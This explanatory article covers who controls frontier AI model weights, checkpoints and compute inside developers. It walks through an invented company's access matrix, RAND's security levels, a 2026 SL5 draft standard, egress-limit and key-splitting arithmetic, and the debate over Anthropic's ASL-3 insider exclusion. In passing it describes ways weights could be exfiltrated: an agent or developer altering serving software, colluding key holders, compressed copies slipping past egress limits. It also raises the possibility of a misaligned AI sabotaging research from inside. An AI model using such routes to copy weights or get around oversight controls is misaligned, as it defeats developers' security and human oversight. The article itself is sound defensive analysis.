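# Control over frontier AI model weights, checkpoints and compute inside the companies that develop them

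## What weights, checkpoints and compute are, and what it means to control them

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend heavily to train these models, and the result is a set of files. Anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model without asking the company. Some developers publish their files for anyone to download, while others keep them secret and sell only the model's answers.

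Keeping weights and checkpoints secret is largely an internal matter. Employees, contractors, hosting firms and software agents all work with the files or the computers and need different permissions, so several of them can have some control over a model at once. "Control" also has another meaning in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way. Control over weights and compute, by contrast, concerns who can get access to the files and the machines.

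### Numbers, files and processors

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model is a neural network, a large web of connected nodes, and each weight represents the strength of one connection. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly. They are then stored like any other data, and OpenAI describes them as sequences of numbers in a file, in a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. To run the model, a person also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the design that fixes how the nodes connect. An attacker might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft.

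The size of the file follows from the number of weights, or parameters, and the space each one takes up. For a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

One model of this size is Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It has one trillion parameters in an 8-bit format, or one byte per parameter, according to the model card that FriendliAI reproduces. At two bytes per parameter, the file would be twice as large. Either version fits on a portable drive, but moving it out over a monitored network takes time, which matters to security planners.

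Compute means the processors and processor time a company uses to train and run models. Training a model takes far more compute than producing a single answer. RAND cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while producing a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) from a finished model costs less than half a cent. These figures are from 2024 and prices have changed since, but the gap explains why people try to steal weights. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that someone who has the weights avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more if talent and infrastructure are included.

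A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, often together with the data needed to restart from there. Most of that extra data is optimizer state. The usual training methods keep two running statistics for every weight, which determine how far the next step should move it. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software, notes that training cannot restart successfully without them. They also make the checkpoint much larger than the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts a checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 840 gigabytes, or twelve bytes per parameter: four for a high-precision copy of the weight and four for each of the two statistics. At that rate, a checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes up about 12 terabytes. Someone who only wants to run that model can leave out the optimizer state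 and convert the weights to a one-byte format, which reduces the data they need to take to about 1 terabyte.

### From the training run to the customer

During training, software splits the model's weights and optimizer state into pieces, called shards, and spreads them over many processors. Processor memory loses its contents when a machine fails, so the machines regularly write their shards to lasting storage, typically every few hundred steps (*BitSnap*, 2025). According to *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), serious training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, write to large shared file systems and keep checkpoints from several steps in case a fault is discovered late. Engineers who are only debugging may write to a local disk instead.

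While training continues, automatic evaluation jobs fetch recent checkpoints and test them on separate machines. When the first and longest stage of training ends, other teams load the result onto their own processors and fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, specialised datasets. Each fine-tuned version is a new set of weights with its own checkpoints. The earlier checkpoints remain worth protecting because they contain most of what the model learned from its main training data and have not been through the later training that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests.

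Wan and colleagues counted how often ByteDance had to adapt a checkpoint to a new arrangement of processors. Over six months, this happened 1,870 times when training resumed, 13,080 times when a model moved from one stage to another, and 19,844 times for evaluations. The counts combine text, image and video models, and an adaptation does not necessarily create a new file. Under ByteDance's older method, a separate job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. The newer software, which engineers built to save time, rearranges the data during loading and so also leaves fewer extra checkpoint files.

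Serving the model to customers creates more copies of its weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that one running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while a model in high demand needs thousands. At thirty chips a copy, three thousand chips would hold a hundred complete copies in memory. Outside evaluators also often test a development checkpoint before release, though they can do this through an interface without receiving the files. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

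### What "control" can mean

Ownership is a legal claim to a thing, which an owner can have without holding the thing. For information such as weights, the claim rests on intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers these far from perfectly effective, especially across borders. Custody means physically or technically holding a thing for someone else, as a warehouse stores furniture or a cloud company stores files. Possession is a legal status that combines factual control of a thing with the intention to hold it. The exact test varies between bodies of law, and property law determines whether a file can be possessed.

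Engineers care more about what a person can do. Read access is the ability to obtain the weights themselves, and so copy them. Use access is the ability to get outputs from the model without obtaining its weights, which is what a paying customer has. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws a similar line for outside evaluators. "Black-box" access covers only questions and answers, "grey-box" access exposes some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access extends to the weights. RAND observes that most jobs involving weights do not require flexible read access, so a company can offer an interface that runs the model and resists copying. Use access can still harm the owner through distillation, in which a developer trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. The second model may reproduce some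 of the first model's abilities even though the developer never had access to its weights.

A person may also be able to modify the files, delete them, grant others access or shut others out. These powers are separate from read access. Someone who can read a file but has no permission to change it can still copy it and change the copy, while permission to delete a file may not include the ability to open it. The strongest of these powers is exclusive control, the ability to use a thing and to prevent everyone else from using it.

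Authorised access is what the organisation has granted to a person or program. Effective access is everything that person or program could reach with the permissions and physical access it has or can obtain, whether or not the organisation intended it. The two diverge when a permission remains after the project that needed it has ended, or when several services share one powerful account. In August 2026, after a security incident involving its systems and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI described measures that can narrow this gap. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had reconfigured its research environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services and reduce standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. It does not say that the privileges had been wider than OpenAI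 intended, or that anyone had used them to reach weights.

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems. People disagree about whether the term includes a hosting company's staff, and the answer determines whom a company's promises about insiders cover. Two common safeguards limit what insiders can do. Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a request for access before it takes effect. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected computing environment in a given time. OpenAI has described both kinds of measure for its unreleased weights. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists approval by several people, restrictions on outgoing traffic, and a tool that grants researchers the least access they need for a fixed period.

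### An invented company

Tarn is an imaginary developer with one finished model. The model runs in a data centre that belongs to a separate hosting firm.

A researcher at Tarn studies how the model answers medical questions. She sends it thousands of prompts a day and knows its behavior better than anyone, but she has only use access. If she left tomorrow, she could take her notes and the model's replies, but not its weights.

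An engineer on the serving team can read the files because he converts them into the format the servers use. He can copy them and alter his copy, but he doesn't have permission to overwrite or delete the master version. He also runs a software agent that tests his conversions overnight. The agent works under his account, so it can read whatever he can.

The administrator who manages permissions cannot open the files, but she can add any account, including her own, to the group that may read them. Her effective access therefore includes the weights, although her authorised access does not. If Tarn brought in two-party authorisation, she would need a colleague's approval, unless she could also switch off the rule. OpenAI has advertised a job of this kind, and the recruitment notice, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes a team that builds the access systems protecting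 model weights across multiple cloud environments.

The hosting firm owns the machines and has custody of Tarn's files. Its technicians can remove a disk or cut the power. They can read the disk if Tarn did not encrypt it or if they hold the keys. Data that a processor is working on needs separate protection. Most developers rent their computing power, apart from a few giants such as Google and Meta. Developers still try to keep authority over the people involved. In its statement on security for projects with national governments, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of all personnel with access to its models.

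Tarn's chief executive has no login. He can order the engineer to copy the weights, the administrator to open or close an account, and the host, within the terms of its contract, to shut the machines down. These orders take effect only if somebody carries them out. If the administrator refuses, he can dismiss her, but he then needs another person with the same permissions. He therefore seems to have some control over the model, though he could not readily take it himself. Any rights in the weights belong to Tarn, the company, which can act only through these people and their machines.

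### Copies and processors

Now suppose the engineer copies the weights to a drive and resigns. Tarn still has the master file, and the model goes on answering customers, because weights are non-rivalrous, meaning one person can use them without reducing another's use. Because nothing is missing, Tarn has to discover the theft from other evidence, such as access logs or an unusual flow of data, and logs won't show copying from a system that doesn't keep them.

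If the engineer hands over the drive and Tarn wipes it, Tarn knows that this drive no longer holds the weights, but not whether a second drive does. Similarly, a partner or host can honestly certify that it deleted its copy without Tarn learning whether others exist. Tarn can prove that it has the use of its model by running it, but to prove exclusive control it would have to show that no usable copy exists beyond its reach, including copies that nobody at Tarn may ever have seen. If few people had read access and the records are good, Tarn can have strong evidence, though not proof, that no such copy exists.

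If one thief secretly holds a copy, Tarn strictly no longer has exclusive control, though it may still be keeping everyone else out. Once the weights are published, it can no longer do that either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that nobody can recall an openly released model, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is public. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it acknowledged in the accompanying documentation that it could not add protections or revoke access if determined attackers altered them. A company keeps more control when it grants only use access. OpenAI told the US government that it had offered GPT-3 through an online interface partly because it could adjust access later if harmful applications were discovered.

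Compute is rivalrous, meaning that capacity used for one job is unavailable for another. An employee who takes a thousand chips for a private project leaves colleagues with a thousand fewer. Compute is also easier to take back than copied weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* observes that whoever possesses a chip can generally shut others out, if necessary by disconnecting its network or power, and that an owner can easily expel intruders after detecting them. The owner cannot recover the lost processor time but regains full use of the chips. Expelling an intruder who has already copied the weights does not restore exclusive control of them.

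A thief who copies a model's weights still needs processors to run it, so control of compute matters even after control of the weights is lost. A few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy, and cloud companies rent far more than that to ordinary customers. If the thief rents chips this way, the cloud company might be the only party able to notice. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts record keeping and enforcement among the latent capacities of cloud providers, but to recognise a stolen model, a provider would have to monitor what its customers compute, and customers have privacy reasons to object.

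## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

A company that wants to keep exclusive control of its weights has to decide how many copies to make, who may access them, and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. RAND's 2024 study, published after the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral, sets out five levels of protection to guide those decisions. A 2026 draft standard describes the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), in more detail.

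### How RAND built the levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four more were former employees of such companies. The others were six government specialists in national security, six security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats.

The team sorted attackers into five groups by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. It then listed 38 ways someone might reach a model's weights, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The team included a method if it found a real case, if most experts who commented on the method thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The list includes extra copies with weaker protection and access that the organisation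 has approved, both of which are problems of internal control.

Experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 on how likely each group of attackers was to succeed with it against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND generally put a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks, and revised the resulting lists with the experts. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the study did not test whether a company that followed the lists would withstand the attackers. RAND says the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

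The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the two highest levels. Some thought SL3's defences would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk.

### What each level requires

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level and intended attacker | Copies of the weights | Authorised people | Permitted interfaces | Insider programme |
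|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs | Mainly in cloud data centres, though other copies may exist | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of access | No special limits | Basic security training |
| SL2: professionals making opportunistic attacks | On servers only, with a block on stray copies or regular searches for them | Relevant employees, including the whole development team concerned | Internal network, with a hardware security key | Regular training and practice phishing emails |
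| SL3: criminal groups and insiders | In a few central locations, with several people approving each new copy | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access | Reviewed functions, limited output or an isolated room | Background checks, repeated screening and a reporting system |
| SL4: standard operations by leading state groups | In protected set-ups physically separate from other systems | As SL3, and no one person or pair can enter without further approval | Specialised hardware with a cap on total output | Government-style monitoring and occasional integrity tests |
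| SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | In a completely isolated network or sealed devices | As SL4, and nobody works with the system alone | Very few outside connections, or a sealed device that cannot output weights | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for key staff |

SL1 and SL2 largely rely on employees to behave well. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, RAND assumes that an insider may be hostile, so even authorised staff should not be given files that they could simply copy.

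Many staff can instead use a small set of functions that the security team has judged hard to abuse. For example, a researcher can fine-tune the model by passing data through it and sending back the corrections that training requires, without opening the weight files. Staff who need more freedom can run any code on a server that limits its output (RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour). They can also work directly with the weights in an isolated room that has no outside connections, where no storage device may be brought in or taken out. The suggested limits are 100 people for the server, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making new copies of the weights.

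Experts disagreed particularly about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Safer interfaces ease this conflict, but many researchers would have to change how they work. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives its users the full weights.

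At SL3, RAND lets a company keep its weights in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, on machines that no other customer shares, but says that no third-party service should have access to the weights. The hosting firm would then store the files without being able to read them. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could comply with SL4 at all.

The insider programmes become more intrusive as the levels rise. At SL3, everyone passes a background check, and people with access to weights or other sensitive systems undergo extensive screening every six months. Staff also learn what to report. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. SL4 adds a programme comparable to the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. Employees also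 receive instructions for going outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. RAND would vet investors too, because they could press a company to weaken its security.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The design it considered most robust depends on sealed devices that would store the weights, run or fine-tune the model internally, and have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

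### Counting who has access

The limits of 100, 50 and 20 count the people to whom a company has given a particular kind of access. To find everyone with effective access, the company also has to ask what people could change. Computer scientists describe this with an access matrix, a table with a row for each person or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that the person or program has over that resource. Tarn, the invented developer, might have this matrix after giving its coding agent an account of its own:

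| | Weights | Permission list | Serving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | read | none | run |
| Researcher | none | none | run |
| Administrator | none | change | none |
| Software developer | none | none | change |
| Coding agent | none | none | change |
| Serving software | read | none | none |

Only the engineer has the right to read the weights. The serving software can also read them, because it has to load the model. The administrator doesn't have that right but can grant it to herself. The developer can't open the weights, but he can change the serving software so that it saves a copy where he can reach it. The coding agent could make the same change. The researcher has only use access. Tarn has authorised one person to read the weights, but three people and a software agent have effective access. Anyone else who can direct the agent has it too.

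A person can check a table this small by eye. In 1976 the computer scientists Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether a computer could do the same for any access system. In their model, a system consists of a starting matrix and a list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, can add or remove rights and create or remove people, programs or files. The computer would have to determine whether some sequence of permitted commands could ever put a given right, such as "read", into a cell that did not have it before.

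They proved that no method can answer this correctly for every system, which makes the question undecidable. Their proof constructs a matrix whose commands imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, so that the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s had already led to the result that no general method can tell whether such a machine will ever stop, so none can tell whether the right will leak.

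For some restricted systems, the question is decidable. If every command makes only one change, then any leak that is possible at all is possible within a limited number of steps. With g kinds of right, s people and programs, and o resources (a count that includes the people and programs themselves), that number is at most:

g × (s + 1) × (o + 1) + 1

On this count, Tarn's matrix has three kinds of right, six people and programs, and eight resources, which gives 3 × 7 × 9 + 1 = 190 steps. If each of Tarn's commands made only one change, a computer could try every sequence of up to 190 commands, though the search might take impractically long. The question is also decidable when no command can create new people, programs or files, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states.

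The 1976 result means that no tool can correctly work out who can gain access in every system, but it does not prevent Tarn from working out who can reach its own weights. A real company's system may be one of the difficult ones, since scripts create accounts and change several permissions at once. A cautious company can deliberately overcount by treating everyone who can change the permissions or the relevant software as if they could read the weights.

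Even that count covers only what is in the matrix. It omits software flaws, unlocked server rooms and colleagues who hand over a file. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman excluded trusted users because anyone who holds a right can choose to pass it on, but a company worried about insiders can't exclude them.

RAND's requirements fit the cautious approach. From SL2 upwards, they treat changes to security settings, or to code that can access the weights, as sensitive in the same way as direct access. At SL3, code that accesses the weights must be small and simple, and permissions expire unless renewed. These rules leave a company with less to check when it works out who could reach a file.

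### Two approvals and divided keys

Two-party authorisation would shorten Tarn's list. When the administrator asked to add an account to the permission list, the system would hold the request until a second authorised person approved it, check that this person was not the one who asked, and record both names. If the same rule covered changes to the serving software, it would also stop the developer and the coding agent from reaching the weights alone. A dishonest employee would then need an accomplice, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Anthropic uses two-party authorisation and egress limits to protect some of its models.

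RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval required for security-related code, whether through an override button or by editing the files directly. Turning off this requirement should therefore also take two people. At SL4, RAND adds a delay, for example of at least 24 hours, before a change to the software that handles the weights takes effect. Without the delay, an intruder who controlled two employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else saw it.

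Cryptography can enforce a similar rule. The company encrypts the weights, so that the stored file is useless without a key, and divides the key among n people in such a way that any k of them can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a widely used method for this in 1979. When k is two, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7 and the company picks this line:

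y = 7 + 3x

Three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, 7. A holder with only one point can draw a line from it to any possible key, so learns nothing about which is correct. When k is three, the method uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic based on remainders, which ensures that fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the key.

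If any three of five shares can open the file, the company can lose two shares and still open it, and two dishonest holders cannot open it by themselves. But any of the ten possible groups of three holders could collude to open it. Adding spare shares protects against loss but increases the number of such groups.

The protection also ends once the holders combine their shares. The complete key then exists on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy it. Someone with both the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights without anyone's consent. To prevent this, the company can rebuild the key inside protected hardware that uses it without releasing it. The decrypted weights must stay inside as well, because anyone who copies them does not need the key. RAND's SL4 relies on processors of this kind, which would run only approved code and output only the model's answers.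 The processors available in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks on the chip.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An egress limit slows down the loss of weights over a network even if approvals and encryption have failed, because it does not depend on anyone recognising the thief. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time it takes to leave depends on the connection:

At 1 gigabit per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

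At 1 megabit per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

Over the faster connection, a one-terabyte model could be stolen in a few hours. Over the slower one, the transfer would take three months, giving the security team more time to notice. At RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour, it would take about 285 years.

These times are optimistic, since a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND advises companies to assume that someone could reduce each weight to four bits, halving a file that uses one byte per weight. Part of a model might also be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore recommends planning as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size. At 1 megabit per second, 100 gigabytes would take a little over nine days to transfer.

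Individual allowances can also add up. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month, and gives 50 as an example of a maximum number of accounts. One researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but fifty working together, or one intruder controlling all their accounts, would need two months. A limit on total output would prevent this. RAND's example is 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Fifty researchers using their full allowances would reach that limit in about six days, so a company could not combine it with full allowances for all of them.

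Leaving room for customers is harder still. At SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit the total output of a protected set-up to a fraction of the weights' size, such as 5 per cent a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. If a token of English text takes up about four bytes, the set-up could send roughly 400 tokens a second across all its users, enough for only a handful of conversations at once. The company could add more set-ups, but each would contain another copy of the weights to protect.

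RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought they were an extremely useful safeguard that need not interfere much with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to that work. Judging by the arithmetic, a strict cap seems realistic for a research model with few users but much less so for a popular commercial service.

### The SL5 Standard of 2026

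Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) designed the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mainly for companies that use their models internally for AI research. They expect a company close to automating that research to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1 from March 2026. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of public knowledge. The draft concentrates on buildings and chips because they take years to prepare, aiming to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

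The design puts the protected weights, and every system that needs direct access to them, in isolated zones called weight enclaves on a network with no internet connection. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody can write a new program and immediately run it there. When a protected model writes code for a research experiment, that code runs in a confined environment on the same network but outside the enclave.

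A physical bandwidth limit restricts what can leave each enclave. The limit is built into the hardware, so it still works if an intruder defeats the software or nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the limit and list the right threshold among their open questions. To leave room for useful traffic, a company can process results inside the enclave and send out only what people need, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the output. If a small model needed SL5 protection, the company would need other controls.

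Larger transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media. This is a serious obstacle to training one model across several sites, because the processors normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. The draft mentions a speculative alternative in which sites would exchange updates once a day. It also raises the question of whether any long-distance connection could be secure enough against a state to make the rule unnecessary.

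The personnel rules sort every job into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone completes a detailed background form modelled on the US government's. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Any two-party authorisation that involves the weights must include at least one custodian. Custodians accept some restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

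Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough for this threat. Governments have powers and information that companies lack, so a company may need classified contracts, information from the state or a new law. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens, and how much staff monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Under their draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its buildings, and they ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

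Suitable hardware may not arrive in time either. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs do not aim to resist physical attack. The draft classifies a misaligned AI model as a distinct kind of insider threat, but this version contains no measures specific to it. The general restrictions on code and network access would apply to an agent such as Tarn's.

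The standard remains a proposal. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI are acknowledged as contributors, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The SL5 Task Force states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach SL5, and considers it likely that, without a change of course, automated AI research will arrive before SL5 is reached. According to *Guy*, a staff profile from the AI safety research programme MATS, the team is building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a US national programme to develop the missing hardware, software and personnel security.

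### Why ideas are harder to hold

Egress limits and enclaves work because weights are large files that can stay on a few machines. Knowledge of how to build a better model is much harder to contain. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the five levels to techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It notes that these insights are often compact and exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories at the same time.

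A one-page description of a new training method might take up 2,000 bytes, which would pass through an egress limit of 400 kilobytes an hour in 18 seconds. An employee who remembers the method could disclose it without using the network. Two-party authorisation and encryption can restrict who reads the page, but researchers have to understand the method to use it, and they can still describe it to others after they leave the company and lose their accounts.

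With such knowledge of the latest techniques, a rival could get much more from the chips it already had. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. The experts they consulted thought that every group of attackers, including amateurs, could feasibly exploit human and organisational weaknesses. Employees may also give ideas away by accident in casual conversations or conference talks.

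Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing information so that each person learns only the part they need. This reduces the number of people who know a whole method, but makes it harder for researchers to build on one another's work. At the two highest levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. The report therefore allows for different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. It still treats secure weights as a precondition for secure ideas, because someone who obtains a model's weights can work out some of the techniques used to make it.

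## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the meaning of insider

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The level comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment, first published in 2023, to strengthen safeguards as its models become more dangerous. One part of ASL-3 makes it harder for customers to get help with weapons from the model, and the other protects the weights from theft. RAND designed its similarly named SL3 to withstand hostile insiders, but Anthropic amended its policy shortly before the release so that ASL-3 did not have to withstand the insiders with the most access. Six months later, the company's staff and a prominent critic disagreed about who those insiders were.

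### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic concentrates on weights because a thief who ran them on other machines would escape its monitoring and its filters for dangerous requests. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

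The security half requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers covered: political hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. The standard excludes both states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other organisations with comparable resources. Anthropic had promised that if it could not show that it met the standard, it would restrict the model's release and further training and, as a last resort, delete the weights.

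Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically, so the security team has fewer open permissions to watch.

Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until stealing a model's weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. Building the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, as RAND recommends at its highest security level.

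Other controls protect the computers and code around the weights. Company devices block programs that the security team has not approved. In the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, some changes need extra reviews, and every change needs a cryptographic signature. Claude helps review routine changes there, especially to less sensitive files, so a model already plays a small part in protecting model weights.

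On paper, the standard also covers weights on other companies' machines, because Anthropic requires the companies that host its models to apply equivalent controls. These include role-based access, code review by several people, protection against insider threats, audit logs, and approval for access to model deployments.

Nearly all of this is Anthropic's own account. Outside auditors examined the initial design and suggested important improvements, and the company hires specialists to attack its systems. An outside firm is meant to review compliance with the policy about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the protections work. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. A bypass can in practice give someone access that the ordinary rules would deny, and the company did not state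 how many there were.

### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Until 14 May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled insiders whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and, separately, all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

The footnote defines "sophisticated" by an insider's access rather than skill. "Basic insider risk" comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated insider risk" comes from one who has persistent access or can request time-limited access. An expert hacker in the sales department who has no such access would therefore be a basic insider, and a careless engineer who can request access would be a sophisticated one.

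Everyone who uses the two-party authorisation system can request access to weights, so the standard does not require protection against any of them. Anthropic still applies the control to them, but no longer has to show that it would stop them. The standard does still require protection against a criminal group that hijacks an engineer's account, although the security team may see the same account making the same request whether the group or the engineer is using it.

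The definition also refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader than access to the weights themselves. At Tarn, the engineer who converts the files is clearly a sophisticated insider. The researcher who only sends prompts is harder to classify, because she has use access to a server that processes the weights but cannot read them. If use access counts, nearly everyone at Tarn is a sophisticated insider, which is presumably not what Anthropic meant.

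Anthropic gave two reasons for the change, one for each kind of danger that ASL-3 addresses. The first danger was weapons. Anthropic feared scenarios in which large numbers of people have access to a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the relatively few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. The second danger was an AI system able to do a junior researcher's job, which might sabotage the company's work from inside without any theft.

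The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because a single employee could publish the weights, and everyone who downloaded them could then remove the safeguards. The argument works only if theft by any of these employees is improbable. That may well be true of a small, carefully chosen group, but it depends on the size of the group, which Anthropic did not disclose.

Under the amendment, Anthropic no longer had to protect against more sophisticated insider threats to meet the ASL-3 standard. But when it announced ASL-3 later that month, it promised to keep improving its protections against them.

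### Who counts as an insider at a cloud company

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. On the same day Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude. Because Claude was widely available in these companies' cloud services, Habryka inferred that its weights were in many of their ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of the companies could order a team to take the weights, and the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

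He put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 per cent, and he did not think Anthropic was especially reckless to use their data centres. He objected that Anthropic's safety policy did not mean what it appeared to promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, instead thought the May amendment had put Habryka's scenario out of scope, because people with the relevant access at a host were insiders too. He pointed to guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which defines insiders by authorised access rather than employment.

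The two answers are hard to reconcile, because Anthropic would not need to exclude a host's staff from the threats its policy covers if its protections already stopped them. If the policy does exclude them, protection in the cloud may still be good, but the policy does not require it to be good enough to stop them.

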